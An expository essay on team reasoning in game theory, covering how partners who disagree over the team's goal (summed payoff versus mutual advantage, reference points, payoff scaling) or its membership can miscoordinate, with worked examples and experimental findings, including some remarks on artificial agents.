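# Miscoordination when partners disagree about the team's goal or its members

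## What partners must share to act as a team

In team reasoning, each member of a group asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that would be best for the group, and does their own part of it. Philosophers and economists developed the theory to explain cooperation that standard game theory cannot, and it applies to artificial agents as well as to people. A team reasoner needs a team goal, the ranking of outcomes used to identify the best combination, and a team boundary, the set of parties the reasoner counts as members. Two partners may both reason as a team but differ over the goal or the boundary. Each then carries out one part of a different plan. This can lead to miscoordination, in which the partners' choices do not fit together and the outcome is worse for them than one they could have reached.

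### The Hi-Lo game

The usual starting point is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot communicate each choose Hi or Lo, and they receive a payoff only if their choices match.

| | Column player: Hi | Column player: Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much a player wants an outcome, so each player here prefers the outcome worth 2 to the outcome worth 1. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

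A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium. So is both choosing Lo, since a player who switched to Hi alone would get 0 instead of 1. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Of the two equilibria, only both choosing Hi is Pareto efficient, because both players would gain by moving together from Lo to Hi.

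Most people find the game trivial. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) reports an experiment in which 56 students faced two versions of it. Hi paid ten times as much as Lo in one version, while the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each version, 54 of the students chose Hi.

Standard game theory has trouble explaining why choosing Hi is rational. It assumes best-response reasoning, in which a player forms a belief about what the partner will do and picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose the row player thinks the partner will choose Hi with probability p. Choosing Hi is then worth 2p on average and choosing Lo is worth 1 − p, so Hi is better only if p is above one third. But the partner's choice depends in the same way on a belief about the row player. Assuming that both are rational, and know each other to be rational,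 does not determine these beliefs. Choosing Hi is rational if both expect Hi, but so is choosing Lo if both expect Lo. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, notes that the advice is always conditional on what the other player does. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, point out a third equilibrium, where both players randomise and choose Hi only one time in three. Each would then earn two thirds of a point on average, less than they would get from settling on Lo.

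A team reasoner compares the four combinations of choices, sees that both choosing Hi is best for the pair, and concludes that their own part is to choose Hi. They don't need to predict the partner's choice separately.

Best-response reasoning can also lead a player to choose Hi if she guesses that her partner will choose at random, because she then expects 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo. Cognitive hierarchy theory, the main rival explanation that Karpus and Gold discuss, builds on this idea by assuming that some players choose at random, others respond to the random choosers, and others respond to those. So the fact that 54 of the 56 students chose Hi does not prove that any of them reasoned as a team, and Gold and Sugden accept that either kind of reasoning can lead to the same choice. They object that the rival account has to assume imperfect rationality somewhere to explain behaviour in a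 very simple game.

Making the players care about each other does not solve the problem either. In Hi-Lo their payoffs are already identical, so altruism changes nothing. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, make the point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In their version, the payoffs are 8 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 10 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects. If both players care only about the average payoff, these outcomes are worth 8, 6 and 5. That is another Hi-Lo game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Similarly, two artificial agents given the same objective may still lack a way to settle on the better equilibrium.

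### The reasoning, premise by premise

Gold and Sugden present team reasoning as an argument that any member of a group can work through alone. In it, S is the group, U is a function that scores every outcome, and A is a combination of actions, one for each member.

1. I am a member of S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Every member of S wants U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge in S.
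4. A gives a higher value of U than any other combination, and this is common knowledge in S.

The conclusion is that I should do my part of A.

Premise 1 specifies who belongs to the group S, which can be any size. If S contains only the person reasoning, the argument becomes ordinary individual decision-making, which is why Gold and Sugden treat individual reasoning as a special case of it.

Premise 2 concerns group identification, which here means thinking of the group as a unit that acts in pursuit of a single objective. Goodwill is not enough, because a generous person who asks "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" still treats the two players as separate agents. Theorists disagree about how people come to identify with a group, and a reasoner may be unsure whether a partner does so at all.

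Premise 3 gives the team goal, but the pure theory does not specify what that goal is. One way to specify it is with a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by combining all parties' payoffs. For example, a rule that adds payoffs gives 4 to the outcome where both choose Hi. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) also considers rules that take the smallest payoff or multiply the payoffs.

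Premise 4 requires a single best combination. If two combinations are tied for best, the argument gives no conclusion, and the members need another way to choose between them.

The last three premises all involve common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The premises require this because each member's part makes sense only alongside the others' parts. If I know that we share a goal but doubt that you know it, I have less reason to count on you.

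Taken literally, this is a very high standard, and people seem to act on much less. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports an experiment with a coordination game in which uncertainty about arrival times gave players a few levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" but never the endless series. The players tried to coordinate anyway, and the researchers' explanation is that a moderate number of levels becomes practically indistinguishable from common knowledge. Robert Sugden, one of the theory's founders, uses a looser condition in his version. Members need reason to believe that the others identify with the group and accept its objective, and repeated experience can provide it. If strangers in a town generally give directions when asked, each resident has some evidence that the others will do their part. These looser standards make teamwork possible in practice, but they also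 allow partners to feel sure of a shared understanding that they do not have.

The argument largely carries over to software. Under the formal rule in *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021), if an action is optimal for an agent in a given team role, the agent is expected to perform it when the time comes. Someone still has to specify the team and the collective payoff that defines "optimal".

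### What Hi-Lo hides

Hi-Lo illustrates well why team reasoning matters, but it is a poor example of how that reasoning can go wrong because it makes premises 1 and 3 look harmless.

Partners can have different team goals and still favor the same outcome in Hi-Lo. If they add their payoffs, both choosing Hi scores 4, both choosing Lo scores 2, and a mismatch scores 0. The scores are 2, 1 and 0 if they use the smaller payoff, and 4, 1 and 0 if they multiply. Hi and Lo both meet a goal that only requires every member to gain relative to some reference point, such as getting nothing. But Karpus and Gold describe a version that selects the largest gain all members share, and only Hi satisfies it. Disagreement about who belongs to the team makes no difference either, because the game affects only the two players and the best outcome is the same whether a reasoner counts one of them or both. Partners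 could therefore keep coordinating on Hi without finding out that they disagree about the team's goal or its members.

In a goal mismatch, partners agree on who the members are but disagree about how the team should rank the outcomes. A small change to the payoffs is enough to produce one. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players want to attend a concert together and must separately choose Bach or Stravinsky.

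| | Column player: Bach | Column player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A partner who adds payoffs chooses Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4, while a partner who maximizes the smaller payoff chooses Stravinsky, where it is 2 rather than 1. They go to different concerts and get nothing. Pareto efficiency doesn't help them choose, since going together to either concert is efficient. Selfishness need not be the cause. If the column player adds payoffs, that player chooses Bach for the team's sake, even though he or she would get more if both chose Stravinsky, and the partners still go to different concerts.

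In a boundary mismatch, partners count different parties as members of the team. Suppose two partners play Hi-Lo, but a third party loses 3 whenever both choose Hi and is otherwise unaffected. Each partner adds up the payoffs of everyone they count as a member. The partner who counts only the two players compares 4 for Hi with 2 for Lo and chooses Hi. The partner who also counts the third party compares 1 for Hi with 2 for Lo and chooses Lo. Both players get 0, which is worse by either partner's calculation than if both had chosen Hi or both had chosen Lo.

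A separate label for this is useful because partners can agree on the formula without agreeing on whom to apply it to. One could also describe it as a goal mismatch, since a sum over two people and a sum over three are different functions. Boundaries concern actions as well as interests, because a plan may rely on a contribution from someone who does not think of themselves as part of the team. Gold and Sugden therefore distinguish the group that reasoners identify with from the set of people who actually identify with it.

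For artificial agents, the question of who is on the team often involves principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agents act. If a company deploys software to negotiate with its suppliers, the company is the software's principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between one principal deploying several agents for a joint task and agents answering to different principals. A single principal can at least try to give all its agents the same goal and list of members. With several principals, an agent could count its own principal, its partner's, or both as members of the team.

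In both kinds of mismatch, each partner can follow the four-premise argument correctly and still act on a false premise. Each wrongly believes that the other shares their U or their S, and takes this to be common knowledge.

### Failures with other causes

Partners can also fail when they agree completely on the goal and the members. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally safe, so premise 4 fails and only a convention can decide between them. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of case by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. A vision model described the road scene to both. The unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers deliberately trained the models on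 conflicting rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, but they show that training each agent to follow its own local rule correctly can make a pair of agents perform worse together.

Without an explicit convention, people often rely on focal points, options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. Asked to match a stranger by naming a number from 1 to 100, many people say 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on problems like this. The models often matched or beat human players, but they did worse where the obvious answer depended on culture. Groups of models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, but a prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans helped a great deal. The players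 in these games agreed on which outcomes were good, but failed to coordinate when they differed over what stood out.

Mismatched conventions are also easier to repair than mismatched goals. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its move and the rest follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. An announcement would also get the concertgoers to the same hall, but it would decide whose idea of the team's goal wins, so they would have a reason to argue over it. Hammond and colleagues reserve "miscoordination" for agents with the same objective and call a failure between agents with different objectives "conflict". Partners with a goal mismatch fit awkwardly into that scheme, because both are trying to do what is best for the team.

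Finally, one partner may not be reasoning as a team member at all, in which case premise 2 is false. According to Gold and Sugden, typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. A cooperator will therefore often meet someone who asked "What should I do?" and defected. Clarifying the team's goal would not help this pair, because one of them is not using that goal to decide.

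These cases can be hard to tell apart by watching what people choose. Karpus and Gold warn that any experiment on team reasoning tests several hypotheses at once, including whether the participants reason as a team and whether the experimenter has correctly guessed their goal. Similarly, in the concert game, a column player who chooses Stravinsky may want the best for the worse-off member, or may simply prefer a payoff of 2 to 1.

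## Summed payoff and mutual advantage as definitions of the team's goal

The two concertgoers failed to meet because one added the payoffs and the other went by the worse-off member's payoff. The theory of team reasoning allows either goal. A common choice is the summed payoff, which the economist Michael Bacharach used to illustrate his version of the theory. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden 2014) defends the main alternative, mutual advantage.

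### Collective interests and common interests

Bacharach described the team's goal as a utility function that scores every combination of actions. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017) report in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* that he mentioned Pareto efficiency as a minimal condition. Adding or averaging the members' payoffs meets that condition, but he offered this only as an example, which several later papers also use. According to Sugden, he also suggested that a team's goal might include principles of fairness from bargaining theory.

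The Pareto condition can leave the team with several possible goals, as it does with the two concerts. To derive cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, must also assume that the team's score rises with each member's payoff, treats the two players alike, and is higher for mutual cooperation than for an outcome in which only one player defects. She finds the last assumption natural because, in the game as usually defined, each player prefers mutual cooperation to an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator. If the players lack that preference, a team that adds payoffs may want one of its members to defect.

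Sugden objects to judging outcomes by a single score for the team, because the best outcome by that score may require some members to lose so that others gain more. He distinguishes the collective interests of a team, considered as one entity, from the common interests of its members, and he thinks that only someone who pursues common interests is cooperating for mutual benefit.

Sugden's Trust Game illustrates the difference. Player A can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send one unit to player B, which creates a net surplus of four. B then either keeps everything, leaving A with −1 and B with 5, or returns A's unit and splits the surplus, leaving both with 2. For Sugden, sending and returning is the only mutually beneficial combination. But the payoffs total 4 whether B keeps or returns. If B cares only about the total, B has no reason to return anything, and A may lose a unit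 even though B sincerely wants the best for the team.

Sugden's formal test uses the maximin payoff, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a combination of actions is mutually beneficial if it gives both players strictly more than their maximin payoffs. In the Trust Game, both maximin payoffs are 0, because A can guarantee 0 by holding and B cannot stop A from holding.

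Larger groups need a second condition, which Sugden explains with three drivers stuck in the same snowdrift, each with a shovel. Clearing a way out costs 6, split equally among those who dig, and is worth 4 to every driver. If two drivers dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. All three do better than their maximin payoff of 0, but Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because the diggers gain nothing from the idle driver's part in the plan. Only the plan in which all three dig, and get 2 each, meets his condition. Summed payoff does not distinguish these plans, since the total is 6 whether one, two or three drivers dig.

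The test also doesn't require the best outcome, so in Hi-Lo, both players choosing Lo passes as well as both choosing Hi. Sugden accepts this because cooperation often means following an existing practice that nobody could have worked out from first principles. Informal conventions about who gives way on the road may not be the best possible, but a driver who follows them still takes part in something mutually beneficial. In Sugden's account, team members also need assurance that enough others will do their part, which bears on who belongs to the team.

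### Measuring mutual advantage

Karpus and Radzvilas keep Sugden's idea that every member should gain, and add a way of saying how much. They first measure each player's individual advantage:

individual advantage = (u − u_ref) / (u_max − u_ref)

Here u is the player's payoff in the outcome, u_ref is a reference point for measuring gains, and u_max is the player's payoff in their favourite outcome. Individual advantage is 0 at the reference point and 1 at the favourite outcome. Mutual advantage is the smallest individual advantage among the players. Suppose two players each have a reference point of 0 and a best payoff of 100, and some outcome gives them 30 and 20. Their individual advantages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the mutual advantage is 0.2. The first player's extra 0.1 does not count because the other player has no matching gain.

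The team's goal is then to maximize mutual advantage among the outcomes that give every player at least their maximin payoff. This condition is slightly weaker than Sugden's requirement that everyone get strictly more.

Karpus and Radzvilas discuss three candidates for the reference point. The simplest is the player's worst payoff in the game. The second is their worst payoff among the rationalisable outcomes, because one might object that sensible players would never reach some of the others. An outcome is rationalisable if each player's choice is a best response to some belief about the other that treats the other as rational. The third is the player's maximin payoff, which comes closest to Sugden's definition.

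In their own examples they use the worst rationalisable payoff as the benchmark. They suggest that people may begin by asking what they could expect as individuals and turn to team reasoning when that question has no clear answer. People would then measure gains from what they had already worked out. Sugden had earlier objected to benchmarks based on individually rational choice. His Market Game is identical to the Trust Game except that B gets −1 from keeping, so self-interest alone leads A to send and B to return. This trade produces no gain over what self-interested players would achieve, yet Sugden thinks that a baker and a customer can still intend to benefit each other.

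### When one partner pays for the mismatch

Karpus and Radzvilas use an altered Prisoner's Dilemma to show how maximising the summed payoff can sacrifice a team member. The table below lists its four outcomes, with the row player's choice and payoff first. Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, and mutual defection is the only rationalisable outcome, so two of the three candidate reference points are 1 for both players. The advantages in the table are measured from 1.

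| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Row's advantage | Column's advantage | Smaller advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 3 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that maximizes the sum of payoffs wants the row player to defect and the column player to cooperate. This is possible because Gold's condition fails: the row player prefers an even chance of 5 or 0, worth 2.5 on average, to a certain 2. A team that pursues mutual advantage wants both to cooperate. It still chooses mutual cooperation under the remaining reference point, the worst payoff in the game, because mutual cooperation scores 2/5 and the next best outcome, mutual defection, scores 1/5.

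Suppose the row player aims for the highest total payoff and the column player aims for mutual advantage. The row player defects, the column player cooperates, and they get 5 and 0. The column player expected 2, and could have guaranteed 1 by defecting. The row player is not necessarily selfish, and in the column player's position would have cooperated and accepted the 0. But a selfish row player would also have defected, so the column player cannot tell from the choice alone whether the row player was exploiting the team or trying to serve it.

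If the players' goals are swapped, both cooperate and get 2 each. The column player, who now judges the team by its summed payoff, was prepared to receive nothing and gets 2, but sees the total of 4 as one point less than the team could have achieved.

Neither pairing produces miscoordination in the strict sense, because no other outcome would be better for both players. The column player cooperates under either goal, so even a mismatched pair carries out one of the two plans in full, and the row player's goal determines which. Watching an agent play only as the column player would therefore not reveal which of these goals it had.

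Karpus and Radzvilas say their measure recommends mutual cooperation in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they discuss. In this version, that is true only if the players cannot randomise. If the row player defects with probability 1/7 and the column player always cooperates, their expected payoffs are 17/7 and 12/7. Each then has an advantage of 5/14, more than the 1/4 from mutual cooperation.

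### When both partners lose

Mismatched goals do more damage when the two plans have no action in common, which is nearly the case in the concert game. Going to hear Bach pays 4 and 1, and going to hear Stravinsky pays 2 and 2. Each concert gives one player their best payoff and the other player half of theirs, so mutual advantage is 1/2 either way, and a partner who pursues it has no reason to prefer either concert. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) has a similar game with the same tie, where Bach pays 6 and 1 and Stravinsky pays 3 and 2.

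Raising the column player's payoff for Stravinsky to 3 breaks the tie. The resulting game is a made-up illustration, and the calculations that follow are not results from the literature.

| | Column player: Bach | Column player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Bach | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

A partner who adds payoffs chooses Bach, which totals 7, over Stravinsky, which totals 6. For a partner who pursues mutual advantage, the reference point is 0 under all three definitions, as long as nobody randomises. Bach gives the row player an advantage of 1 and the column player 1/3, while Stravinsky gives the row player 1/2 and the column player 1. This partner chooses Stravinsky because the smaller of its two advantages, 1/2, is greater than the smaller of Bach's, 1/3.

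They go to different concerts and get nothing. Swapping their roles in the game makes no difference, because each goal assigns both players to a single concert. Each partner would have done better by their own standard if they had given way. The one who adds payoffs would have got a total of 6 instead of 0, and the one who pursues mutual advantage would have got 1/3 instead of 0. Both players prefer attending either concert together to the outcome they reached, so this is miscoordination, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma pairing.

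### Adding payoffs on different scales

Two partners who both add payoffs can fail in the same way. If we multiply the column player's payoffs in the last game by three, the payoffs become 6 and 3 for Bach, and 3 and 9 for Stravinsky, but the column player's preferences stay the same. In standard game theory, payoffs express how a player ranks outcomes and what risks the player would take to get them. With the original numbers, the column player is indifferent between hearing Bach for certain, worth 1, and a one-in-three chance of hearing Stravinsky, worth 3, with a payoff of 0 otherwise. With the new numbers, the choice is between 3 and a one-in-three chance of 9, so the player is still indifferent. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the player's preferences.

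The totals do change, to 9 for Bach and 12 for Stravinsky, so a partner who adds the new numbers chooses Stravinsky. Any multiplier above 1.5 has this effect. If one partner adds the original payoffs and the other adds the tripled ones, they go to different concerts, even though both would say their goal is the largest total and neither has misread what the column player wants. Rescaling doesn't affect mutual advantage, because it divides each player's gain by that player's largest possible gain. The column player's advantage from Bach is 1/3 on either scale.

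Karpus and Radzvilas make the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. They triple the row player's payoffs and add 1 to the column player's. The total for mutual cooperation rises from 4 to 9, but the total when only the row player defects rises from 3 to 10. A team that maximizes the summed payoff therefore switches from mutual cooperation to sacrificing the column player, although neither player's preferences have changed.

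An instruction to maximise the total payoff defines a single goal only if the partners agree on a common unit. Agreeing on one is easy if the payoffs are sums of money and the team only wants to maximise its cash. It is harder if the payoffs represent how much each member cares about the outcome, because expected utility theory provides no basis for equating one player's point with another's. The same problem arises for artificial agents if their designers choose reward scales separately.

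Sugden argues that any function that scores every outcome for a team, and applies to more than a narrow class of games, has to compare members' payoffs in some way. Karpus and Radzvilas accept that their own function does this, because it treats a unit of one player's advantage as equal to a unit of another's. They reply that the function compares how far each player has moved towards their favourite outcome, not how well off the players are.

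Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, defends this reply at greater length. He uses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's zero-one rule, which compares how well people's preferences are satisfied by setting each person's best prospect at 1 and worst at 0. The economist Ken Binmore questions why a comparison should treat Eve, who is jaded and barely cares which of two options she gets, the same as Adam, for whom the difference is enormous. Hausman answers, and Radzvilas agrees, that this objection assumes we can already compare Eve's well-being with Adam's. If we cannot, we have no grounds for saying that Adam has more at stake.

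The answer is consistent, but Karpus and Radzvilas's use of the rule makes Binmore's objection more pressing. Hausman meant the rule to cover everything a person can conceive of, and said he was not proposing to apply it to the options in a single decision. Karpus and Radzvilas set the scale within one game, so a player with a trivial stake counts as much as a player with a large one.

They do allow that partners who can compare well-being should rescale the advantages before taking the smallest. Suppose, in the constructed game, that the row player's whole range of payoffs amounts to half as much well-being as the column player's. The row player's advantages shrink to 1/2 for Bach and 1/4 for Stravinsky, while the column player's stay at 1/3 and 1. The smaller advantage is now 1/3 for Bach and 1/4 for Stravinsky, so the team should choose Bach. A partner who makes this adjustment and a partner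 who does not will go to different concerts, though both are maximising mutual advantage.

### Ties and reference points

Sugden's test avoids these comparisons because it uses only each player's own ranking. An outcome passes if each player prefers it to what they could have guaranteed alone. But both concerts in the constructed game pass, so the partners can't use the test to choose between them. They would need an existing practice to follow.

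Adding payoffs can also leave ties. Karpus and Radzvilas analyse a version of the game Chicken in which one outcome gives the first player 10 and the second player 1, and another reverses these payoffs. A third gives each player 4, and the last gives both nothing. The first two outcomes both total 11, so partners who add payoffs have to guess which one the other is aiming for, and they get nothing if each guesses in their own favour. If the players cannot randomise, mutual advantage selects the outcome worth 4 each. That outcome has a lower total, and either player could gain by deviating from it alone.

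Mutual advantage also produces ties, some of them awkward. Radzvilas describes a game in which two players get nothing unless they match on one of three options, which pay the row and column players 10 and 8, 8 and 10, or 8 and 9. The smaller of the two players' advantages is 0.8 in each case, so the measure ranks all three options equally. But the third option is worse for the column player than the second and no better for the row player, so it fails Bacharach's minimal condition. Karpus and Radzvilas prove only that no other outcome is better for every player than one that maximizes mutual advantage, which doesn't rule out this case.

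A related rule maximises the payoff of the worst-off player. Istrate closes the gap in that rule by excluding any outcome dominated by another with the same minimum payoff. The same fix here would leave the first two options tied. The row and column players prefer different options of the two, and Radzvilas acknowledges that self-interested players would not be indifferent between them.

Theorists disagree about whether a team's goal should take the risk of such ties into account. Karpus and Radzvilas consider an expanded Hi-Lo game with two matching outcomes worth 10 to each partner and one worth 9 to each, where a mismatch is worth nothing. Partners who aim for 10 but can't tell the two outcomes apart will match half the time, which is worth 5 on average. They could be sure of 9 by both choosing the outcome that stands out. Some theorists build this into the goal, for instance by dividing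 the advantage of each tied outcome by the number of tied outcomes. Karpus and Radzvilas prefer to treat what is best for the team and how to coordinate on it as separate questions, because a label, a custom or another feature of the payoffs might also break the tie. Either policy works if both partners adopt it, but if one goes for 9 and the other for one of the 10s, they are certain to get nothing.

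The reference point is the most direct source of disagreement, because two partners can agree on the formula and still use different reference points in it. Karpus and Radzvilas illustrate how much this matters with a game they call High Maximin.

| | Column player: Left | Column player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Up | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: Down | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

If the reference point is the worst rationalisable payoff, it is 0 for both players. Down and Right then gives the row and column players advantages of 9/10 and 1, while Up and Left gives them 1 and 1/10, so the team should choose Down and Right. If the reference point is the maximin payoff, it is 9 for the row player, who can guarantee that much by playing Down. Down and Right then gives the row player no advantage, so the team should choose Up and Left, even though this leaves the column player with 1 instead of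 10.

Karpus and Radzvilas note that the solution changes with the reference point, but they do not work out what happens when the two players use different ones. If the row player measures from the maximin payoff and chooses Up, while the column player measures from the worst rationalisable payoff and chooses Right, both get 0. The row player has then given up a guaranteed 9 for the chance of one more point. If they swap reference points, they choose Down and Left, which gives the row player 9 and the column player 0.

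The example counts against the maximin reference point, since a small gain for one player seems a poor reason to make the other lose so much. It also counts against Sugden's requirement that everyone get strictly more than their maximin payoff, which rules out Down and Right. A defender of that requirement could answer that the row player has no reason to join a team if they would get no more than they can secure alone.

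Karpus and Radzvilas also offer a version of their measure that considers only rationalisable outcomes, so that adding an option no self-interested player would choose cannot change the team's goal. This version gives the same result in Hi-Lo, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leaves only mutual defection, and nothing counts as mutually advantageous. A player who uses it therefore has no team plan to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If that player falls back on self-interest and defects, a partner who uses the standard version will cooperate and get 0.

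### Fairness as a substitute for a team goal

Partners might not need to define a team goal if each of them individually cared about fairness. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (Duijf, 2021) examines whether such concerns can replace team reasoning. The best-known model of these concerns, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, starts with a player's material payoff. It then subtracts a penalty for each point by which the player is behind the other, and an equal or smaller penalty for each point by which the player is ahead.

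In Hi-Lo the penalties never apply, because the players' payoffs are always equal, so both choosing Lo remains an equilibrium. Duijf proves that the same is true of any motivation that, among outcomes where the players' payoffs are equal, favours those where everyone gets more. He also shows that putting weights on one's own and the other player's payoffs cannot make Hi the only solution. Rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness cannot do so either. If both players choose Lo, neither is unkind, because each gives the other 1 and would give 0 by switching to Hi.

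Fairness can do more to help players coordinate when some outcomes are more equal than others. In the constructed concert game, the column player is 5 points behind if both go to hear Bach. If the penalty for being behind is more than one fifth of a point for each point of difference, that outcome is worth less than nothing to the column player, who will choose Stravinsky whatever the row player does. A row player who knows this will choose Stravinsky too. The pair coordinates without a team goal, but only because the column player is averse enough to inequality and the row player knows it. With a smaller penalty, both concerts remain equilibria, so the original coordination problem remains.

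Duijf argues, against the prevailing view among theorists of team reasoning, that a less conventional change to the payoffs can reproduce team reasoning's recommendations, provided that people care about the group actions they take part in. But someone must still say which group action is best. Duijf takes the team's preferences as given and notes that the literature contains only a handful of proposals about what they are.

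His formal model also gives each team a single preference function, so it can describe two partners who think they belong to different teams, but not two members of the same team who rank the outcomes differently. Representing the concertgoers would require giving each member a separate version of the team's goal.

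## Which team goal people adopt in experiments

An agent that teams up with a stranger needs some idea of which team goal that person is likely to have. Economists and psychologists have studied team reasoning with simple games, which strangers usually play for small sums of money without talking to each other. Most of these experiments test whether people reason as a team at all, and fewer show what people think the team is trying to achieve.

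### Why choices often fail to reveal the goal

In 2008 Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose ran an experiment with five games. Karpus and Gold reproduce one of them.

| | Column player: C | Column player: D | Column player: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| Row player: D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Row player: E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose E, although both would do better if they chose C. Slightly more than half of the participants chose the team's best option in four of the games, and 86 per cent chose it in the fifth.

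The researchers assumed that a team wants the highest average payoff, and therefore the highest total. If both players choose C, they get the highest total, 16. But they also get 8 each, which is an equal split and more than the worse-off player gets in any other outcome. Karpus and Gold point out that all the definitions of the team's goal they discuss select the same outcomes in these five games. A participant who chose C may have been trying to maximize the total, pursue mutual advantage or split the payoffs equally.

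Some explanations based on individual reasoning also fit the results, but level-k reasoning, a close relative of cognitive hierarchy theory, does not. A level-1 player assumes that the partner chooses at random and so picks D, which yields an average of 7 points. A level-2 player responds to level 1 by picking E, and players at higher levels also pick E. Sugden suggested that a mixture of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent random choosers would produce the results. Inequity aversion is harder to rule out. A player who expects the partner to choose C can gain 1 point by switching to D, but would then be 4 points ahead. If each point of that lead reduces the player's utility by more than a quarter of a point, staying with C is better.

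Colman, Pulford and Catherine Lawrence used twelve more complicated games in 2014, and some of these look as if they could distinguish between the goals. In one, each player gets 3 if both choose A, while the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 5 if both choose C. Someone who adds payoffs prefers the second outcome, which totals 7 instead of 6. Karpus and Gold say that mutual advantage selects the first, and this is true if players compare gains in points, since the smaller gain is 3 in the first outcome and 2 in the second. But Karpus and Radzvilas's formula measures each player's gain from the worst payoff, 0, as a fraction of their largest possible gain. The smaller fraction is 3/5 for the first outcome and 2/3 for the second, so the formula also selects the second. The first outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which gives self-interested players a reason to choose A too.

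The results were inconclusive. Participants often chose at least two of the three options, or three of the four in the larger games, and Karpus and Gold think many may have chosen at random or responded to a partner they expected to choose at random. Simpler games are more informative.

### Larger payoffs or a sure match

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published two experiments in 2010, one run in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Players had to match on one of several options that they could tell apart only by their payoffs. In a typical game, three options paid each player 10 for a match and a fourth paid each 9. As in the expanded Hi-Lo game, only the unique option, the 9, offered a sure match. No level-k player above level 0 would choose it, because choosing a 10 has a higher expected payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

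Large majorities chose the unique option in games like this in Amsterdam, but not in Nottingham. Later accounts differ on the Nottingham results. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report that participants chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Karpus and Gold read the results as closer to cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues speculated that other tasks in the same session had affected the choices. The Amsterdam participants had also been picking the odd one out from sets of words, while the Nottingham tasks gave people more room to pick favourites.

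These games pay both players equally, so they cannot show whether people care more about the total payoff or about equality. They do show that people who share a goal may differ over whether to allow for the risk of a mismatch.

### Total payoff or equality

In 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested games in which equality conflicted with the total payoff. Players had to choose the same slice from a pie of three, one of which was a different colour from the others. In one game, one of the similar slices paid the first player 10 and the second 5, and the other paid the reverse. The odd slice paid each player 5, which was the lowest total, yet 83 per cent chose it. In another game, the similar slices paid 6 and 5, or the reverse, and the odd slice paid 7 and 5. The odd slice now had the highest total, but only 29 per cent chose it.

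In a similar experiment by Zoë Bett and colleagues in 2016, only the payoffs distinguished the third option from the other two. If both players chose the same option, they earned 6 and 7 from one of these and 7 and 6 from the other. Everyone chose the third option when it paid 6 each, and 77.8 per cent chose it when it paid 5 each, even though both players would have earned more by matching on either of the others.

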